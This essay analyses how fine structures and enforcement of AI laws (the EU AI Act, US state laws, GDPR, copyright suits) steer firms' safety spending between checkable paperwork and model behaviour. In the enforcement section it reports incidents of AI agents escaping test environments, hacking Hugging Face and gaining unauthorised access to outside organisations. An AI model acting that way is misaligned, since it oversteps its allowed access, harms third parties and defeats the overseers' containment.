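# How Penalty Structures Shape Which Safety Failures Firms Invest in Preventing

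## How a penalty influences spending on prevention

A penalty structure is the set of rules that determine what triggers a penalty, how large it can be, how likely an authority is to impose it and what reduces it. Economists have written about such rules since the eighteenth century, mainly to work out how severe a punishment must be before people obey the law. Their reasoning also applies to a firm that faces several dangers and cannot pay to control them all. If fines for poor record-keeping are heavy and nearly certain, while fines for a dangerous product are rare, the firm has a financial reason to fix its records first, even if the product does more damage.

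A small AI developer might have €400,000 to spend on safety in a year and face two risks. Its training data is so badly documented that nobody at the company knows where parts of it came from, and its model may act harmfully after release, for instance by deleting a customer's files during a routine task. The budget is too small to address both risks fully. How the developer divides it depends partly on its engineers' view of each risk and partly on how much each failure would cost the company.

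### The parts of a penalty structure

The trigger is the fact that makes a firm liable, such as a missing record, a skipped test, a forbidden act or an injury. Legislators also decide whether that fact is enough by itself (strict liability) or whether the authority must show that the firm fell below some standard of conduct (fault-based liability).

Statutes usually cap fines, and where they do not, the firm's wealth limits what it can pay. The authority calculates the fine from a base, which is either a fixed sum or a share of turnover. A fixed €1 million fine could put a start-up out of business but barely affect a company with billions in sales, which is one reason the EU's AI Act includes shares of turnover in its fine tiers. In practice, the link between firm size and penalty can be weak. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999)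 found no significant relation between the size of a polluting firm and the penalties it paid, and could explain very little of why one violator paid more than another. A firm that cannot predict its fine will have trouble deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The authority also has to detect the failure and then prove that the firm broke a rule. If a model deletes the wrong files, the customer will notice at once, but a regulator may still struggle to show that the developer broke a rule. Finally, many laws reduce the fine for a firm that reports its own breach, cooperates or repairs the damage. A firm that counts on a 50% reduction will treat a fine of 4,000 as a fine of 2,000.

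### From inputs to outcomes

Penalty triggers differ in how close they are to the harm that legislators want to prevent. Inputs are the furthest from it, procedures and behaviour are closer, and outcomes are the closest.

| Trigger | Chemical storage | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The firm uses a substandard tank | The developer has no record of where its training data came from |
| Procedure | The firm skips the yearly inspection | The developer skips a required test before release |
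| Behaviour | The tank leaks | The model deletes files that nobody asked it to delete |
| Outcome | The chemical poisons a river | A hospital loses patient records and treats people wrongly |

*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) contrasts fining a firm for using a substandard tank with fining it for a spill. Economists call the first an act-based sanction, which applies whether or not anyone is harmed, and the second a harm-based sanction, which applies only after harm occurs. Public authorities mostly punish acts, as *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) observes of safety, environmental and many financial rules.

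A trigger further along the line may be harder or easier to prove than an earlier one. Polinsky and Shavell give an example of each. An inspector may find it easier to check whether an oil shipper maintains its holding tanks than to find out which ship leaked. But police may easily catch a driver who has caused an accident and never notice one who merely speeds. The origin of training data is an auditable input, which an outsider can check from records. One visit can also expose many breaches of rules on such inputs, much as a tax auditor may find several infractions in one return. An inspector reading a developer's files could check a long list of documentation duties with little extra work, but might learn less about what the model does once customers are using it.

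### The optimal fine

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). It holds that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery. Raising either the probability of conviction or the severity of punishment reduces offences. But catching people is expensive, so Becker looked for the policy that minimises society's total loss, rather than one that prevents every offence. This loss is the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Fines have almost no social cost because they only move money from one party to another.

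What matters to a firm that is indifferent to risk is the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority imposes it. Such a firm will weigh the full harm if its expected penalty equals the harm. Writing *h* for the harm, *p* for the probability of detection and *f* for the fine, this requires *p* × *f* = *h*, and so

*f* = *h* / *p*.

The fine for a breach should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so if the harm is 1,000 and the authority detects one breach in four, the fine should be 4,000. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this formula back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They also describe a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it away. Suppose hauling costs 600 and the discharge does harm of 1,000. If the firm is fined one time in four, a fine of 1,000 costs it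 250 on average, so it pollutes. A fine of 4,000 costs it 1,000 on average, so it hauls. If hauling cost 1,500, the firm would pollute and risk the fine, and in this theory it should, because prevention would cost more than the harm.

On paper, then, poor detection is no obstacle. The authority can make up for it with a larger fine, and may even save money that way. In one of Shavell's examples, a fine of $1,000 imposed 10% of the time deters a risk-neutral person exactly as well as a fine of $10,000 imposed 1% of the time, and the state can employ fewer inspectors. If this always worked, a law could punish hard-to-detect model behaviour as effectively as missing paperwork. Shavell lists several reasons why it does not always work:

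- Wealth limits what anyone can pay. Someone with $5,000 who stands to gain $100 from an offence, and who faces a 1% chance of punishment, has an expected penalty of at most $50. No fine will deter that person.
- People think a punishment should fit the gravity of the act. A $200 fine for littering may be correct by the formula and still look unfair.
- The authority may not know the probability. For a restaurant with an unsafe kitchen it would have to estimate the chance of an inspection, of a report by an employee and of a customer noticing something wrong.
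- Offenders may not know the probability either, and people handle small probabilities badly.

Mistaken verdicts weaken deterrence further. In Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 survey, after detecting someone, an authority may wrongly acquit an offender, with probability *a*, or convict an innocent party, with probability *c*. An offender then expects to pay *p*(1 − *a*)*f*, and an innocent party expects to pay *pcf*. The incentive to obey is the difference between these sums, *p*(1 − *a* − *c*)*f*. With a fine of 4,000, detection at 25%, wrongful acquittals at 20% and wrongful convictions at 10%, errors reduce that incentive from 1,000 to 700. Careful work therefore protects a developer less from penalties when courts find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones.

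### How far a firm spends

The theory so far treats a breach as a choice, but for most safety failures a firm chooses only how much to spend on making the failure less likely. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of a failure after the firm has spent *x* on preventing it, and let *L* be the expected penalty plus all other expected losses to the firm if the failure happens. The firm minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*L*, so it keeps spending until another euro would reduce *q*(*x*)*L* by less than a euro.

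Suppose the developer with €400,000 is certain to have both failures, bad records and harmful model behaviour, if it does nothing. The figures that follow are invented and in thousands of euros. Each 100 the developer spends on preventing one failure halves that failure's remaining probability. The maximum fine for either is 4,000. The authority detects and proves bad records 25% of the time and harmful behaviour 4% of the time, so the expected penalties are 1,000 for bad records and 160 for harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour would also cost the developer an average of 500 in lost customers. The expected harm to the public is 10,000 from harmful behaviour and 1,000 from bad records.

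| Each further 100 spent | Bad records: penalty saved | Harmful behaviour: penalty saved | Harmful behaviour: penalty and custom saved | Harmful behaviour: public harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 80 | 330 | 5,000 |
| Second | 250 | 40 | 165 | 2,500 |
| Third | 125 | 20 | 83 | 1,250 |
| Fourth | 63 | 10 | 41 | 625 |

A developer that considered only fines would spend 300 on its records and nothing on the model's behaviour, because even the first 100 spent on behaviour would save just 80. If it also counted lost customers, it would spend 200 on each. If it had to pay for all the public harm, it would spend the full 400 on behaviour. Under the formula, achieving that through fines alone would require a fine of 10,000 / 0.04 = 250,000, more than sixty times the ceiling.

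Nobody knows how fast safety spending reduces the probability of failure, and the halving is assumed for convenience, but diminishing returns are a common assumption. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes them in a model where one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a customer-service chatbot. Accidents become less frequent as the supplier and the firms collect more safety-training data, but each additional example helps less. In the main version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The supplier still has some reason to invest, because it can negotiate higher fees for a safer language model. But it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers, so it may invest less than would maximise even the industry's own profits. In the economic model, a legal minimum level of safety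 raises investment and cuts profits, and a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy considers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and not catastrophes.

### Losses other than fines

In the developer's example, the prospect of losing customers provided most of the incentive to protect the public from the model. Whether it does so in reality depends on who gets hurt. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) measured how much market value companies lost when they broke environmental law. The losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damaged reputation could account for little of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the work with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. For false accounting,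 however, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) calculated that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

A plausible explanation is that false financial statements harm the firm's investors, customers and suppliers, who can change their terms or stop dealing with it. Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the firm and so can't respond this way. If the same holds for AI, a developer has strong commercial reasons to stop its model from deleting a client's files, and much weaker ones to stop it from helping a client defraud somebody else. Legal penalties matter most in the second kind of case.

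Reputation also affects how large the fine should be. According to Wehrly in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, the total expected penalty, legal and reputational together, should equal the social cost of the activity. If detection would cost a firm 600 in lost reputation, the fine of 4,000 in the earlier example could fall to 3,400.

AI developers have begun to list such losses themselves. In an October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large legal claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Developers can also lose staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described the alarm after a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

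Commercial losses do not always push firms towards caution. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company's prospectus warns that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the company stood to lose business by keeping those restrictions.

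A firm may also care about things other than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The theory simplifies by assuming that firms seek only profit, and how far a real developer departs from that assumption is an empirical question.

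### The hypothesis

Some worry that heavy AI fines for things an auditor can check will lead firms to produce paperwork while neglecting dangerous model behaviour. This worry combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Penalties favour checkable items.** The expected penalty is higher for failures that an auditor can establish from records than for harmful model behaviour. This is a claim about law and enforcement, and a high maximum fine does not settle it, because the probability counts as much as the sum.
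2. **Firms shift effort towards those items.** Developers move money and attention to whatever carries the higher expected penalty, and take some of it from work on model behaviour. They might instead enlarge the safety budget, or go on funding that work for fear of losing customers.
3. **The shift leaves greater risks less well controlled.** The neglected risks are more serious than the ones that receive the attention, and the paperwork does little to reduce them. This would fail if good records of training data also helped developers to prevent harmful behaviour.

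## What AI laws punish, and how heavily

Whether AI penalties favour what auditors can check depends first on what the laws punish. An early draft of the EU's AI Act supports the worry that they do, because it put breaches of its training data rules in the highest fine tier, above breaches of its risk management rules. The Act in force sets the same maximum fine for both, and its data rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The largest sum an AI developer is known to have agreed to pay over training data came from an American copyright lawsuit.

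### The data rules in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) proposed to ban a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. It also set duties for "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products or are used in listed fields such as recruitment. Article 10 required providers to document how they collected and prepared their data, examine it for bias and make sure it was relevant, representative and free of errors. An inspector could check much of this from records, but would need more than records to judge whether a dataset was representative. Article 9 required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.

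The Commission proposed fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover or €30 million, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and for breaches of the data governance rules in Article 10. The ceiling was 2% or €10 million for misleading the authorities, and 4% or €20 million for all other breaches, including failure to manage risk under Article 9. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €120 million for poor data governance and €80 million for poor risk management. In the proposal's recitals, where EU legislators give their reasons, the Commission justified the data rules by saying that bad data can make a system unsafe or discriminatory, but it did not explain why breaching them should carry a higher fine than breaching the other rules.

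National governments then negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU, which France chaired in early 2022. The Council's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022) moved Article 10 down to the 4% tier. According to an introductory note, the edits were meant to adapt fines for small firms and clarify the maximum fines for prohibited practices and for other breaches. The note contains no argument that data failures deserved less than 6%.

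Some of the drafting looks hasty. The French text capped fines for small firms at 3% of turnover in every tier, even for misleading information, where the cap for large companies was 2%. It also left Article 10 in the top tier for EU institutions, which would have paid up to €500,000 for breaking that article and up to €250,000 for breaking most others. These inconsistencies make it harder to read the change as a considered judgement about the importance of data.

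The European Parliament partly reversed this shift in June 2023. According to *Fines/Penalties*, a commentary from the time of the negotiations, Parliament put data governance and transparency in a separate middle tier at 4% and halved the ceiling for other high-risk duties to 2%. The commentary interprets the tiers in general as a ranking of breaches by severity but gives no specific reason for the new one. Parliament and the Council settled the final figures in closed talks, and the recitals of the adopted Act do not explain why the middle tier was dropped.

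| Text | Prohibited practices | Data rules | Most other duties | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| French presidency, May 2022 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Parliament, June 2023 | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Act as adopted, 2024 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Firms' effort should depend on the ratio between the ceilings on fines as well as on their height. By that measure, Parliament's text gave firms the most reason to prioritise data, even though its 4% ceiling was lower than the Commission's 6%. The maximum fine for breaking the data rules was twice the maximum for a failure of risk management under Parliament's text, and one and a half times as much under the Commission's. Under the adopted Act, the company with a turnover of €2 billion faces up to €60 million for either.

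The fixed sums in the adopted Act are €35 million, €15 million and €7.5 million. Large companies face the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage, and small ones face the lower. Article 99, which sets these fines, covers the data rules in Article 10 indirectly, by penalizing providers who fail in their general duty to make high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 10. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the consequences of the breach, including how many people it affected, so a fine for a bad dataset can rise with the harm that followed.

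### Behaviour in the top tier

The 7% tier covers some model behaviour. The 2021 proposal banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort people's behaviour, which suggests that the ban required intent. The adopted Act also bans manipulative systems that have this effect regardless of intent, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, goes further by prohibiting AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to produce such images, and any other system where they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning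 the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

A company whose model readily undresses people in photographs could therefore face the Act's heaviest fine even if its records are in order. Regulators can also test for this failure easily, by typing requests and looking at the results. Much dangerous behaviour is harder to reproduce. An agent that breaks out of its test environment once in several thousand runs may never do so during an inspection, and the Act does not list that behaviour as a prohibited practice.

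### General-purpose models

The adopted Act, unlike the 2021 proposal, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

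A separate provision sets the fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

- broke the Act's rules for such models;
- ignored a request for information, or answered it misleadingly;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested;
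- refused the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A missing training summary thus carries the same maximum fine as a failure to control a dangerous model. Neither a model's harmful behaviour nor the damage it does triggers a fine by itself. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the Commission must still show that the provider neglected a duty, for example by failing to assess that risk properly. Proving such neglect is harder than showing that a summary is missing from a website.

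The official text sets a single ceiling for all four triggers, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access. The article calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also notes that 3% is lower than the 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the 6% under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

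### Daily penalties and postponed duties

Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which accumulate each day until a company complies, but it gives the Commission power to impose only fines. The Digital Omnibus created daily penalties for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, but not for the trained models they are built on. The penalties apply to systems under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

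The daily ceiling is 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual sales of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day, which would add up to the equivalent of a 3% fine after 219 days. The penalties are meant to compel a company to answer a formal demand for information, admit inspectors, keep its commitments or take corrective action. They make it expensive to leave a system unrepaired once the AI Office has ordered a repair, but they do not punish the original failure. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its investigation from a company that broke the rules.

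For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus extended the 3% tier to any applicable provision of the Act, including duties that Article 99 does not list. It also limited fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small business, to the smaller of the percentage and the fixed sum in the two lower tiers, but not for prohibited practices.

The Omnibus's main effect on the data rules was to delay them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. No developer can yet be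 fined for breaching Article 10, so that article's current penalties cannot explain why any developer neglects model behaviour today.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Until then it had relied on informal talks with them, which the European Commission called "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

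Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

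The difference in numbers is weak evidence by itself, since the heavier safety duties cover fewer companies. But the way the Commission chose companies for the copyright questions fits the theory of detection. Anyone with a web browser can see that a training summary is missing, so the probability of detecting that failure is close to one. The Commission has no equally easy way to find out which developers have done too little about loss of control.

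Incidents can supply the information instead. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the Commission requested information about both cases after the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Regulators are thus examining model behaviour, at least after incidents have been widely reported.

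It is less clear whether they can punish it. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law. If that exemption protected a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test, the developer would face no fine, however much damage the model did.

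The Commission can investigate behaviour directly. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which should make it harder for the provider to prepare its model for the test. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

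Exclusion from the market could cost more than a fine. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. If a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU were shut out of that market, it would lose revenue worth 3% of its annual worldwide turnover in less than two months. Its loss of profit would be smaller because it would also save some costs. Even so, a developer that looked only at the fine tiers would underestimate how much a dangerous model could cost it.

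The AI Office had announced no fines over general-purpose models by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to impose them. That is a short time for such a case, and the Commission has five years to act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft rule would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. Campaigners want faster action, and an open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to support the full range of sanctions, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

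National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and many were slow to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A 7% ceiling on fines will deter little in a country that has no authority in place to impose them.

### Three American states

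California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. These laws regulate paperwork and procedure more than what a model does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The Illinois law is similar, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

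| Law | Main triggers | Ceiling | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Unpublished framework or report, unreported incident, false statement about catastrophic risk, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Unpublished framework, incident not reported within 72 hours, false statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
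| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Unpublished framework, unreported incident, no independent audit (from 2028) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The maximum fines in California and New York are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under Article 101, and the percentage falls as revenue grows. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company with $20 billion in revenue would need 600 violations at $1 million each to reach 3%.

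In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's by removing the ban and cutting the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

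California comes closest to punishing unsafe conduct by penalising a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promises to test every model for the ability to run cyberattacks and then skips the test, the state can fine it. How strict the rule is depends on what the company chose to promise.

### What bad data can cost under other laws

Developers can be fined over training data under the GDPR as well as under AI laws. The GDPR has two tiers of fines. Poor record-keeping and weak security carry up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. Using personal data without a legal basis, or ignoring people's rights over their data, carries up to 4% or €20 million, again whichever is higher. A developer that collected personal information from the web without a valid legal basis would therefore face a higher maximum fine than one that broke the AI Act's rules for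 general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximums are €80 million under the GDPR and €60 million under the AI Act. The combined €140 million is an upper limit, because authorities are supposed to keep combined penalties proportionate.

Copyright infringement can cost far more, because the damages have no ceiling tied to turnover. In the United States, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, although the work must normally have been registered in time. The owner does not have to prove financial loss, so these damages resemble an act-based sanction. They are multiplied by the number of works, and a training dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of books.

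Three authors sued Anthropic on behalf of a large group of writers and publishers. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was "fair use", which American copyright law permits, but that this did not excuse downloading books from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, and to destroy the files.

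At the minimum of $750 per work, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million. At the maximum for wilful infringement, it would have owed about $72 billion. Its sales were then running at about $5 billion a year. Article 101 would have allowed a fine of at most 3% of those sales, or about $150 million, which is a tenth of the settlement.

Anthropic paid the settlement over how it obtained the books. The case did not concern whether the books made its models inaccurate, biased or dangerous. A developer could avoid a similar payment by buying the books, even though its model might behave exactly as before.

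### Which triggers carry the most money

The table lists the main ceilings for the company with a turnover of €2 billion. The copyright row shows the ceiling if the company had copied 100,000 registered books from pirate libraries.

| Failure | Law | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 100,000 pirated books | US copyright law | $15 billion if wilful, or about $300 million at the Anthropic rate |
| Offering a system that readily makes sexual images of real people | AI Act, prohibited practices | €140 million |
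| Using personal data without a legal basis | GDPR | €80 million |
| Not publishing a summary of training data | AI Act, Article 101 | €60 million |
| Not assessing or reducing systemic risks | AI Act, Article 101 | €60 million |
| Breaking its own safety framework | California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act reserves its heaviest fines for prohibited practices, including some things that models do, and sets the same maximum fine for poor documentation as for poor control of systemic risk. On paper, then, the Act does not punish data failures more heavily than others, but copyright law makes a data failure the most expensive one on the list.

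The imbalance is greater in actual payments. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment is far more than any known penalty for the behaviour of a general-purpose model, and the AI Office has not yet imposed any penalties. Data-protection authorities have also issued very large fines. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, though for sending users' data to the United States and not for training AI.

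The claim that penalties favour checkable items therefore has some support, but the payments have resulted from lawsuits rather than the audits that the claim assumes. Authors found the pirated books themselves and sued because they stood to receive the damages. Victims of a model's behaviour can also sue, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, so the share of payments that is for model behaviour could still change.

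## How unequal penalties move effort between risks

A heavy penalty for one failure does not by itself take effort away from preventing another, although the worry about AI fines assumes it does. A developer that faces a steep fine for missing data records could hire two archivists and leave its model testers to their usual work. Whether it takes the testers' time instead depends on how each kind of work affects the cost of the other. In the earlier example, each euro spent on records left one less for the model because the developer's budget was fixed at €400,000, but real budgets can grow.

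### Teaching to the test

Economists first analyzed this problem for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing. In 1989, one South Carolina teacher even gave her geography students test answers to improve her own rating.

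In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears the burden of that effort. The employer benefits from the effort but cannot see it directly, and instead sees a set of measurements, each equal to the result of the worker's effort plus a random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. These rates motivate the worker, but they also direct the worker's attention, because when one task has a high rate, the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the others.

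The main result is that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when a competing task is hard to measure. For a school that can test basic skills but cannot measure thinking skills at all, and a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

*a* = *v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂.

Here *v*₁ is the value to the school of another hour on basic skills, *v*₂ is the value of another hour on thinking skills, and *k* is the time the teacher takes from thinking skills for each extra hour on basic skills. If an hour of basic skills is worth 10, an hour of thinking skills is worth 16, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of thinking skills, the school should pay a rate of 2 rather than 10. Measurement errors and a dislike of risk lower the rate further. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, *k* is negative and the school should pay more than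 10.

The formula applies only if teachers do some work on thinking skills without being paid extra for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they make some effort even on a flat salary. In an extreme case, a flat fee is best even when one task is easy to measure. Home renovation contracts, for example, rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner cannot easily measure a builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and if the job would be worthless without them, any bonus for speed does more harm than good. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

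Some evidence from actual contracts fits the theory. Electronics manufacturers tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains took at most 10% of sales from the franchisees who ran most of their restaurants, which gave franchisees a strong reason to sell more. But the chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus. This supports the prediction about how employers write contracts, but it is only indirect evidence that workers would have neglected the unmeasured tasks under stronger incentives.

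### From wages to fines

Under a penalty law, the regulator is in the employer's position and the firm is in the worker's. The firm's incentive is the expected penalty it avoids with each additional unit of prevention, rather than a rate of pay. A heavy fine for poor records then does hidden harm if record-keeping takes time from work that the regulator can barely check.

The comparison is imperfect. An employer chooses weak incentives where measurement is poor, but a regulator may be unable to avoid a low expected penalty for harmful behaviour, because detection is poor and fines are capped.

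Removing an incentive also affects a firm differently from the worker in the model. On a flat salary, the worker is willing to divide a normal day's effort as the employer asks. A firm that no longer faces a data fine has no such reason to follow the regulator's wishes. It might move the freed staff to testing its AI model for dangerous behaviour, or to building a feature that customers will pay for. Lighter data fines therefore help most in a firm that already has another reason to work on behaviour, such as a fear of losing customers.

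Pay for performance can reward each additional unit of effort, whereas many fines give a firm no reason to do more once it complies. Once a developer has published a complete summary of its training data, for example, more work on the summary doesn't reduce the risk of a penalty, so even an enormous fine for omitting it would divert only a limited amount of time from other work. A duty to make data representative has no obvious end, so a developer worried about fines could keep spending on it for years.

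### A firm with two tasks

Suppose a firm chooses how much effort to put into preventing data breaches and model behaviour breaches, and each unit of effort prevents one breach. The authority detects 50% of data breaches and fines the firm 20 for each one it detects, so a unit of data effort saves an expected 10 in fines. It detects only 10% of behaviour breaches and fines the firm 60 for each one, so a unit of behaviour effort saves an expected 6. The firm therefore has a stronger incentive to prevent data breaches, even though the fine for behaviour breaches is three times larger.

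The firm's total cost of effort is

½(*d*² + *b*²) + *k* × *d* × *b*.

The squared terms mean that each task becomes more expensive as the firm does more of it. The last term is the interaction between the tasks. If *k* is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive. As before, the firm expands each task until another unit costs as much as it saves:

*d* + *k* × *b* = 10

*b* + *k* × *d* = 6.

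With *k* = 0.5, the firm chooses *d* = 9.33 and *b* = 1.33. It does so much data work that even the first unit of behaviour work costs 4.67, so it adds little more before the cost reaches the 6 that a unit saves. If the authority reduces the data fine from 20 to 12, a unit of data effort also saves only 6, and the firm chooses 4 units of each. Total effort falls from 10.67 to 8, so a regulator that judged the reform by total compliance spending would think the reform had failed, even though effort on behaviour triples.

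| Interaction | Penalty saved per unit of data effort | Data effort *d* | Behaviour effort *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 10 | 9.33 | 1.33 |
| Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks are independent (*k* = 0) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Tasks are independent (*k* = 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 10 | 17.33 | 14.67 |
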